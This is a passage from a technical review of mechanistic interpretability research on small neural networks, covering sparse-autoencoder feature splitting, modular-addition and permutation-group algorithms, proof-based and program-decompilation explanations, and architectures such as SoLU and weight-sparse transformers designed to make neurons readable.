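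Features for common words split as well. The smallest dictionary has a feature for "the" in mathematical writing, which raises the probability of words such as "denominator" and "remainder". A larger one has a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning, which raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in writing about gravitation and field theory, which does the same for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to "the". Features from a small dictionary sometimes merge as well as split, so the pattern isn't a simple tree.

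Splitting also explains some features that had looked like mistakes. In small dictionaries, certain features respond to every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word, even though the model could get the same effect from the direct path without using any neurons. In larger dictionaries, the group found that the single "P" feature splits into several, each of which responds in a different context and has different effects on the output.

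The model itself may not have a hundred features for "the", because the autoencoder's sparsity penalty could create them. Suppose the model represents "the" and "physics" by two perpendicular directions of length 1. A dictionary with a feature for each needs a strength of 1 on both, which adds 2 to the penalty. A single feature of length 1 for "the in physics", pointing halfway between them, reproduces the same activations with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41. If the dictionary has enough room, the penalty therefore favors learning the combination even if the model represents the two separately.

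Bricken and colleagues consider this possibility but believe the combined features are at least partly real. If "the" and "physics" had separate directions, their effects on the logits would add up. The model could raise the logits of words that follow "the" and of words that occur in physics, but it could not give an extra increase to the nouns that follow "the" in physics. A combined feature lets the model make that more precise prediction, which lowers the loss, and an MLP layer is well suited to computing such combinations.

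"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries return summaries of it. If so, researchers need not choose exactly the right dictionary size, and a small dictionary could serve as an overview of a large model. The paper also allows that some features may form continuous families with no natural units. Larger dictionaries could then keep dividing them indefinitely, and the model would have no definite number of features.

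### Loops through the text

In a one-layer transformer, the output of the MLP layer goes straight to the logits, so no feature can feed into another inside the model. But when the model generates text, each new token becomes part of its input. One feature can raise the probability of a token, and that token can then activate another feature at the next step.

The simplest loop has one feature. The base64 feature raises the probability of tokens such as "Qg" and "zA", and if the model outputs one of them, the same feature is active again. Two features can also alternate, as in variable names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, where one is active on the words in capitals and predicts an underscore, and the other is active on the underscore and predicts more capitals. Two features alternate in Tamil text too, because a character usually takes two tokens, the first for the approximate block of characters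 and the second for the character itself. A group of four features can produce simple HTML, with line breaks and indentation between the tags.

Bricken and colleagues compare these systems to finite state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states according to simple rules. The comparison works best for the 512-feature dictionary, because features split in larger dictionaries and make each system more complicated. Even in the 512-feature dictionary, the HTML system omits what happens after a token like "href", which begins a link.

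One of the larger dictionaries contains a chain of features that reproduces part of a stock phrase from software licences, "merchantability or fitness for a particular purpose". The phrase must have appeared many times in the training data, and the model appears to have memorised it.

During training, the model only processed text from the dataset, so its features were not trained to form these loops. The model learned which tokens tend to follow others, and the loops arise when it applies this to its own output. A model trained by reinforcement learning on text it had generated might develop loops that serve a purpose.

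### How much of the layer do the features explain?

The dictionary of 4,096 features recovers 79% of the loss. The one with 32 times as many features (131,072) and the same sparsity penalty recovers 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues ask readers to take these numbers "with a significant grain of salt". They concede that zeroing the layer is too harsh a baseline. They also expect a long tail of rare features that each add very little, so the last few per cent could require far more features than all the rest. The measure also counts every feature in full, including features that no one can interpret and weak activations that do not fit a feature's description.

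A stricter test would replace each feature's activation with the value predicted from its written description, and then measure the loss. The group considered this but found the straightforward version too expensive. A large language model would have to make a prediction for every feature at every token, and the group estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens. The 79% therefore measures how much of the layer's work passes through the features, and the share that a person could explain is smaller by an unknown amount.

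### Nanda's replication and the rare features

Nanda (2023) repeated the experiment in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, using another one-layer transformer with 2,048 neurons and a smoother activation function than ReLU. This model was trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. His dictionary had 16,384 features, or eight per neuron, the same ratio as in the 4,096-feature run. It took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

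It recovered 92% of the loss. Nanda also replaced the activations with their average, which doesn't depend on the text, and this alone recovered 25%. Measured from there instead of from zero, his 92% becomes (92 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 89%, so the zero baseline makes the result look only slightly better in this model.

Excluding the rarest features, six of the first eight he read made sense. One was active on headlines and titles, and another on phrases like "and I", where it made the ending "'ll" more likely. Eight is a small sample, and his code had a bug that let the lengths of the feature directions drift. He also measured how many neurons each feature was spread over. About 4% of features came mostly from one neuron, another 4% from two to ten, and the remaining 92% from many. The Arabic-script feature, with its 27 sizeable entries, seems typical.

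About 60% of the features in Nanda's dictionary were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and they appeared to mean nothing. Removing all these rare features lowered the loss recovered by only one percentage point. Yet their encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, nearly all pointed in the same direction, and on one input 95% of them were active together. Their decoder directions had little in common. When Nanda trained a second autoencoder with a different random start, its rare features shared almost exactly the same encoder direction, so he guessed that this direction reflected something real in the transformer.

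He could not find out what the direction shared by the rare features represented. He read the texts on which these features were most active and saw little pattern. The direction did not correspond to a few neurons, a few output tokens or the average activation. He then trained another autoencoder whose weights had to be perpendicular to that direction, and a new cluster of rare features formed around a different one.

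Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) offers a preliminary explanation. Some features have not learned a useful direction by the time the sparsity penalty begins to suppress them. Whenever such a feature is active, training pushes it towards inactivity, and one way to do this is through neurons that are only weakly active throughout the dataset. The autoencoder subtracts a baseline from each neuron's activation before encoding it. If one such neuron has a baseline of 0.1 and an activation that is almost always 0, the encoder receives −0.1 on nearly every token, and a weight of 5 on this neuron lowers the feature's input by 0.5 each time. All the failing features come to use the same neurons in this way, so their encoder weights align. These neurons are part of the transformer, which would explain why a second autoencoder learned the same direction.

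If this is right, the rare features are failures of training, and they had no meaning for Nanda to find. They were a minor problem in the 4,096-feature dictionary. In very wide dictionaries, Anthropic says, they were the majority, so researchers have found far fewer interpretable features in the 512 neurons than the 131,072 entries in the largest dictionary.

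## Can a one-layer model be fully understood on a narrow task?

Adding two numbers follows a known rule, unlike predicting ordinary text, and researchers can check an explanation of the model against every possible input.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The model reads the two numbers followed by an equals sign, where it predicts the answer. It has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and represents each token as a vector of 128 numbers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

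The model soon got every training pair right but still failed on pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorising the training pairs wouldn't have let it answer unseen ones, so by then it must have learned a general method.

The method places the numbers around a circle. With w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here k is the frequency, the number of times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle. A full turn changes nothing, just as subtracting 113 changes nothing in modular addition, so the model can add the numbers by adding their angles. The attention and MLP layers do this with two identities:

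cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrices then give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. This last step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store.

One example is 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The identities give 0.62 and 0.78 for the sum, which are the cosine and sine for 1, the right answer. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates and how they change when the model adds the scores from further frequencies.

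| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

With extra frequencies, the right answer's lead over its nearest rival grows from 0.38 to 3.50. They matter more with 113 numbers, because the lead on a single circle is only about 0.0015. The trained model uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on another.

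### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the model's weights and activations were periodic. They then applied a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding table. Only six of 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the model used five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of each neuron's variance. The matrix from neurons to logits has 113 rows, but ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, described it almost exactly.

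The researchers then used ablations to test whether the model depends on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a model would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

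If the model had relied partly on some other method, deleting the rest of the logits should have raised its loss. The loss fell instead, which is strong evidence that the remainder is noise, though the improvement is tiny in absolute terms because the original loss was only 0.00000024.

The explanation also let the researchers track how the circular method developed during training. They measured how much of the model's performance depended on the five frequencies, and found that the method formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen pairs was still poor. That performance improved suddenly afterwards, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. From the accuracy curve alone, the model would have appeared to learn the method all at once.

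### Another way to add

The identities require the model to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and compared an ordinary model with one whose attention weights were constant. The ordinary model used the method of Nanda and colleagues, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The model with constant attention used a different method, the Pizza.

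With constant attention weights, the heads can only add or average the two embeddings. The average lies halfway between two points on the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, so the MLP layer has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The resulting scores are

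Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. A model can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

The researchers used this weakness to tell the methods apart by reducing each model's embeddings to a single circle. The constant-attention model's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. The ordinary model's accuracy did not depend on a − b. For the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A formula for the wrong algorithm can fit most of a model's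 output, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for an explanation.

The researchers also trained models that mixed learned and constant attention in different proportions. The method changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention rose, and wider models needed a larger share to switch. Both methods can reach 100% accuracy, so accuracy would not have revealed the change.

Many models used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs had embeddings that passed the researchers' strict test for circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the paper leaves the methods those models used for future work. Nanda and colleagues' account still holds for the model they studied, but a new model trained on the same task needs its own analysis.

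A model can look more complicated than it is when researchers describe it in the wrong terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime use only a few frequencies when analyzed with the Fourier transform suited to multiplication. The networks had seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. The paper attributes this to analyzing them with a transform suited to addition.

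The method it describes turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, or 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A network can therefore arrange the numbers around the circle by their exponents and add the angles as before.

### Two explanations of the same network

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element. Another is S₅, the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Researchers trained networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle with the same effect. These networks have one layer of ReLU neurons and no attention, so they are simpler than a one-layer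 transformer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained them with representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing the two shuffles in turn. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

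ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a. If c is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock is a special case.

The logits supported this account. Two representations, one of single numbers and one of 4 × 4 matrices, explained 84.8% of their variance. Using only that part of the logits cut the loss by 70%, and removing the other part left the loss unchanged. Networks trained from different random starts used different representations and learned them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that networks share a general method but not its details.

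*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) recreated the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. It found that the inputs to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, each shared by a family of shuffles called a coset. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that put card 5 in first place.

In one example, two neurons test whether two shuffles together move card 5 to place 1. Let j be the place where the first shuffle puts card 5, and let k be the place from which the second shuffle takes the card it puts in place 1. Card 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when j = k. The second shuffle adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to one neuron's input as k goes from 1 to 5, and the first adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as j goes from 1 to 5. The total is 2(j − k), which is zero only if j and k match. The ReLU sets negative totals to zero, but the other neuron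 has the opposite signs and is active in those cases, so the two outputs add up to 2|j − k|. If either neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that puts card 5 in place 1. There are 25 such combinations of card and place, and together they identify the answer.

Both groups had tested their explanations by intervening on the network. Stander and colleagues concluded that even in such a simple setting, it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation.

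Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier papers had missed. The 4 × 4 matrices for shuffles of five cards permute a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A typical neuron belongs to a pair of vectors b and b′ from this set, and the shuffle x contributes

bᵀ ρ(x) a

to its input, where a is a fixed vector. This is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), which is why Chughtai and colleagues found representations in the weights. But ρ(x) only moves b to one of the five vectors, so the sum can take at most five values, which is the pattern Stander and colleagues saw. The two groups had each described one aspect of the same weights.

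Wu and colleagues tested the combined account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for trained networks, following the approach of Gross and colleagues. For 45% of the networks trained on S₅, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% about three times faster than by running the network on every pair. They had no guarantee that strong for the other 55%. With only the earlier explanations, they found no useful guarantee that was faster than checking every pair. This favours the combined account, although a failure to find a proof doesn't show that none exists.

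### An explanation as a shorter proof

In this kind of proof, a program takes a model's weights and an explanation of them, and returns a percentage that the model's accuracy can't fall below. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the program has to bound every difference between the explanation and the actual weights. A bad explanation can lead to a useless guarantee, such as 0%, but never a false one.

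Gross and colleagues developed the approach on their models that attend to the largest of four numbers and copy it. Suppose the input is 12, 50, 30, 41, so the model must output 50, and 12 and 30 might interfere. A head's output is a weighted average, so 12 and 30 together can do no more harm than the worse of the two would do in both positions. If the model is right on 12, 50, 12, 41 and on 30, 50, 30, 41, along with a few similar inputs, it must also be right on the original. A proof therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, and the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power.

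Shorter proofs rely more heavily on the explanation. If attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is, a proof can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst case for the group. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models, including these four:

| Strategy | Operations | Unexplained quantities | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
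| Run every input | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into its paths | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Same, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

The third column gives an estimate of how many numbers one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully if the explanation is right. This estimate falls as the proofs get shorter, which supports the idea that a short proof requires understanding.

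The guarantee falls too, because a short proof combines worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a model adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the last number is small and 0 when it is large, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. The third strategy avoids some of this loss by moving the average effect of the last number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. Without that step, its guarantee drops to 34.9% (last row).

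For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be higher in models whose attention scores were closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. This is evidence that the guarantee measures how faithful an explanation is.

Noise that has no effect in practice can still ruin a guarantee. When the researchers separately simplified each of the four matrices behind the attention scores, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, an explanation could describe everything systematic in a model and still not support a short proof.

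### Models with a few hundred weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on formal explanations of neural networks, uses estimates instead of guarantees. An explanation should let someone estimate a model's accuracy from its weights, without running the model on examples. ARC compares this estimate with the one that random testing would give for the same amount of computation.

Random testing is a strong baseline for estimating a model's accuracy. If the accuracy is 95%, 10,000 random inputs typically give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation has to give an equally accurate estimate with the same amount of compute.

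ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. Some are transformers, but the best-studied are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a short list of hidden values. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number in the sequence.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers. ARC showed that its output is linear in the two inputs within each of a few regions. In most regions the answer is always right, but in the remaining two the model compares the inputs using weights that agree only to about one part in 2,048. This mismatch implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Calculating it took only a handful of operations.

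The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. ARC has also put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters, 16 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 95.3%, but has not succeeded. Some of that model's neurons are easy to describe. One stores roughly the largest number so far, and others store the largest number when certain positions are left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that reaches 99% accuracy. But they could not match most of the trained model's neurons to those in their own network, and 11 of the trained model's 16 neurons have mostly dense connections that are hard to separate. The algorithm they built did not explain the trained model's accuracy.

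In his August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton still described models of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to find an estimate that matches random testing for the 432-parameter model.

This difficulty depends partly on what counts as full understanding. Nanda's transformer is far larger, with 131,072 weights in its MLP layer alone, yet five frequencies account for nearly all of its behaviour. ARC mentions the work on modular addition and group operations as earlier attempts at full understanding, but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding ARC's own models by ARC's definition. A method could also meet ARC's standard without helping a person understand anything, and ARC says its approach is perhaps not best described as "interpretability".

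### From weights back to a program

Another approach is to look for a short program that does what the model does. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, begin by rewriting a transformer as a program in D-RASP, a relative of the C-RASP language. D-RASP's operations correspond to those of a transformer, including one that scores pairs of positions, one that averages information across positions, and one that transforms each position separately.

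For a one-layer model, the rewriting resembles the path expansion. Each input vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, so each head's score splits into four tables: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The program is exactly equivalent to the model if layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear step. But the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it isn't yet an explanation.

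The researchers then remove every part that has little causal effect and try to replace the remaining tables with simple rules, such as "the two tokens are equal" or "this position comes just before that one". They accept the program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the original model at every position that counted in training.

On small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, the method often recovered short, readable programs. One finds the most common symbol by counting, another copies a sequence with an induction head, and another checks brackets by keeping count of them. The method worked on models that still gave right answers on inputs longer than those in training, and failed on models that did not. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models it failed on rely on more entangled mechanisms. Failure could also mean that the language used to write the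 programs lacks the right simple rules, much as the usual Fourier transform made modular multiplication look complicated.

The 90% threshold is lenient, since it allows the program to differ from the model on up to one input in ten. The method also replaces some of the original MLPs with newly trained ones, so parts of the final program imitate the model's behaviour but may not share its mechanism. However, the programs apply to inputs of any length, unlike an analysis of particular examples.

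### What "complete" can mean

The weakest standard for a complete explanation is that it predicts the model's outputs. A list of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 meets this standard for the model of Nanda and colleagues but doesn't explain how the model works. Outputs alone also can't distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm when both always choose the right answer. The standard is useful only if the explanation is much shorter than the list or predicts something else, such as which sums the model will get wrong when it has only one circle.

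An explanation that survives ablation is tied to particular parts of the network. Deleting the parts it leaves out shows whether the model needs them, and replacing neurons with the formula shows whether the formula is accurate enough. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. But this doesn't explain how ReLU neurons come to compute those formulas. In the networks trained on shuffles, interventions also didn't settle which of two explanations was better.

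A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so it can expose gaps that ablation misses. There has been progress towards this standard for modular addition too. Wu and colleagues cite work by Yip and others, who treat the ReLU neurons as approximating an integral by a sum and use this to bound the model's error in linear time. The one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113 is completely understood by the standard of ablation, but a proof also requires showing how well its neurons approximate the trigonometric formulas.

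## Can a small model be trained to be readable?

The methods described so far analyze a network after it has been trained. Researchers can also try to prevent superposition by choosing an architecture or training procedure that leads each neuron to respond to one thing. Bricken and colleagues at first expected such models to predict text much worse, but thought they would still be very useful for research.

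### An activation function that favours single neurons

Many language models use GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the neurons of a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The function multiplies each neuron's input by its own softmax weight. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first outputs about 3.8. If all four have an input of 1, each outputs 0.25. A feature on one neuron passes through almost intact, while a feature spread over many neurons nearly disappears. This creates pressure during training to put features on single neurons.

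This change alone seemed to make the neurons much easier to interpret, but the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation straight after the activation function removed this loss in performance. The resulting models, which ranged from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

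Some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading the passages that activated it most, without knowing which model it came from. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the new activation function and extra normalisation together raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, they raised it only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the old activation function had a share about halfway between those of the original and modified models, so the competition between neurons does not account for the whole gain.

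The normalisation also partly undoes the activation function's effect, because it subtracts the average of the outputs and divides by their standard deviation. For example, if a pattern is spread over four neurons with inputs of 1, −1, 1 and −1, the activation function shrinks it to 0.44, −0.06, 0.44 and −0.06, and the normalisation turns these back into 1, −1, 1 and −1. Someone who inspects the neurons before the normalisation sees faint activity, while the rest of the model receives the pattern at full strength. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect that this is partly why the normalisation restored performance.

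They checked this on a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to the pattern after the normalisation than before it. The test was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the idea that the model has some features on single neurons and others hidden in small activations. The hidden features may be harder to study than in an ordinary model, and easy to overlook. The researchers still considered the change an improvement, because they could understand many more features than before.

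They later doubted the measure because it uses only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. This is a particular problem here because the activation function favors strong activity on single neurons, so the 60% figure probably overstates how readable the neurons are.

### Why a neuron may respond to several things anyway

The Anthropic group went further and trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, which needs several neurons to be active together, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off.

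Suppose a text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each determines a different next token. A model with one neuron can make one prediction when the neuron is on and another when it is off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly. In the other three quarters of cases, it has to spread its probability over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3, so the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens are possible whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore pushes the neuron toward responding to two unrelated features.

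| Neuron is on for | Prediction loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

An on-off neuron lowers the loss by the amount of information in its signal, which is greatest when the neuron is on half the time. With a hundred equally common features, a neuron that is on for one of them lowers the loss from 4.61 to 4.55, and a neuron that is on for fifty lowers it to 3.91. If a single feature made up half of the text, the best neuron would respond only to that feature, but few features of real text are that common.

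The last column shows that the preference depends on the loss function, since the two arrangements do equally well under squared error. Researchers train sparse autoencoders on squared error, so these models are under less pressure to merge unrelated features. Language models train on prediction loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make one fully monosemantic.

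The example is convincing when features far outnumber neurons. If the model had four neurons, with one active at a time, each could represent one feature and the loss would be zero. How polysemantic a sparse model has to be therefore depends on its width and on how many features help it predict its training text.

Korznikov and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a small model can be trained to be readable. They trained a five-layer model on simple stories with the ordinary prediction loss, allowing at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on a token. Its neurons are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss, and its larger number of neurons does not explain the difference. Given written descriptions of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini distinguished examples that activated a neuron from those that didn't 87% of the time for the sparse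 model and 67% for an ordinary model of the same width.

This shows that sparse activations can make a language model's neurons much more readable, though it doesn't refute the claim of Bricken and colleagues, which concerned *fully* monosemantic models. Guessing would score 50% on the test, and the test favoured examples that strongly activated a neuron. Children's stories also need far fewer features than a broad collection of text.

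The same model gives a rare view of polysemanticity as it arises. Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller, ordinary MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one of the sparse layers. It took about 150 sparse neurons to account for 80% of what each neuron in the smaller layer responded to. One neuron in the smaller layer combined four sparse neurons that had nothing obvious in common, including one active on "own" and another on "upon". Each sparse neuron, in turn, was concentrated on about 20 neurons of the smaller layer. Superposition would produce this pattern, although the experiment forced the compression by giving the smaller layer an eighth as many neurons.

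### Keeping most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections instead. In an ordinary MLP layer, every neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. In the sparsest models they trained, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A model needs many connections to use a concept that is spread over many neurons or stream entries, so a tight limit on connections discourages spreading concepts out.

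Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, and all were trained on Python code. After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls gradually over the first half of training. A zeroed weight can return, because the optimiser still updates it, and a large enough update puts it back among the largest. The models also have a separate dense table that maps the current token directly to the logits. This table stores bigram statistics, like the direct path in a one-layer model, so the sparse weights don't have to.

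The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They divided the model into nodes, such as individual neurons or entries of a query, key or value, and treated each nonzero weight between two nodes as an edge.

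Every node gets a switch. Switching a node off ablates it by freezing its activation at its average over the training text, which preserves the node's usual contribution. With the model's weights fixed, a second round of training adjusts the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. The nodes left on and the edges between them are the task's circuit.

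### Closing a string, step by step

The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this code, an opening bracket and the quotation mark after it form one token, which differs for single and double quotes.

The first MLP layer contains two neurons that respond to single and double quote tokens. One is positive for both, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for the double quote and negative for the single quote, so it indicates which kind of quote opened the string.

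A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the record of the quote type as its value. At the end of the string, its query is positive regardless of the current token, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies the record to the final position. A positive value there raises the logit of the closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of the closing single quote.

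This is close to the skip-trigrams of a one-layer attention-only model, except that it works for any present token. This head uses a single number for where to attend and another for what to copy, while a dense head has tables with millions or billions of entries. The two neurons and the two attention entries have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers therefore think someone could have found the circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task.

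Another circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, resembles the K-composition of an induction head. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its initial value. When the name appears again, a later head matches it against the copy and retrieves the value.

A third circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, led to a prediction that the researchers could test. One head attends equally to all tokens and averages a signal that is positive at each opening bracket. A later head then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, which is above the threshold, but the average falls below it, to 0.05, when the same two brackets are among 40 tokens.

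If this explanation is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, and the complete model did. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list also caused it to close two brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability made the mistake on long lists too. Correctly predicting an error that nobody had seen is strong evidence for the explanation.

The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. For the bracket circuit, they also removed redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Its main nodes have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so it would have been hard to find without the task.

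### What sparse connections cost

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction loss. Freezing a circuit's nodes in the complete model badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because the nonzero weights are scattered, while graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion outside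 the hardware built for them.

The group doesn't expect to overcome this completely. It also hasn't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so it sees no prospect of training the most capable models this way.

The researchers therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Both have four layers, and small networks called bridges convert activations between them before each attention and MLP layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together. One training objective was that a run could start in one model, switch to the other partway, and still give the dense model's predictions.

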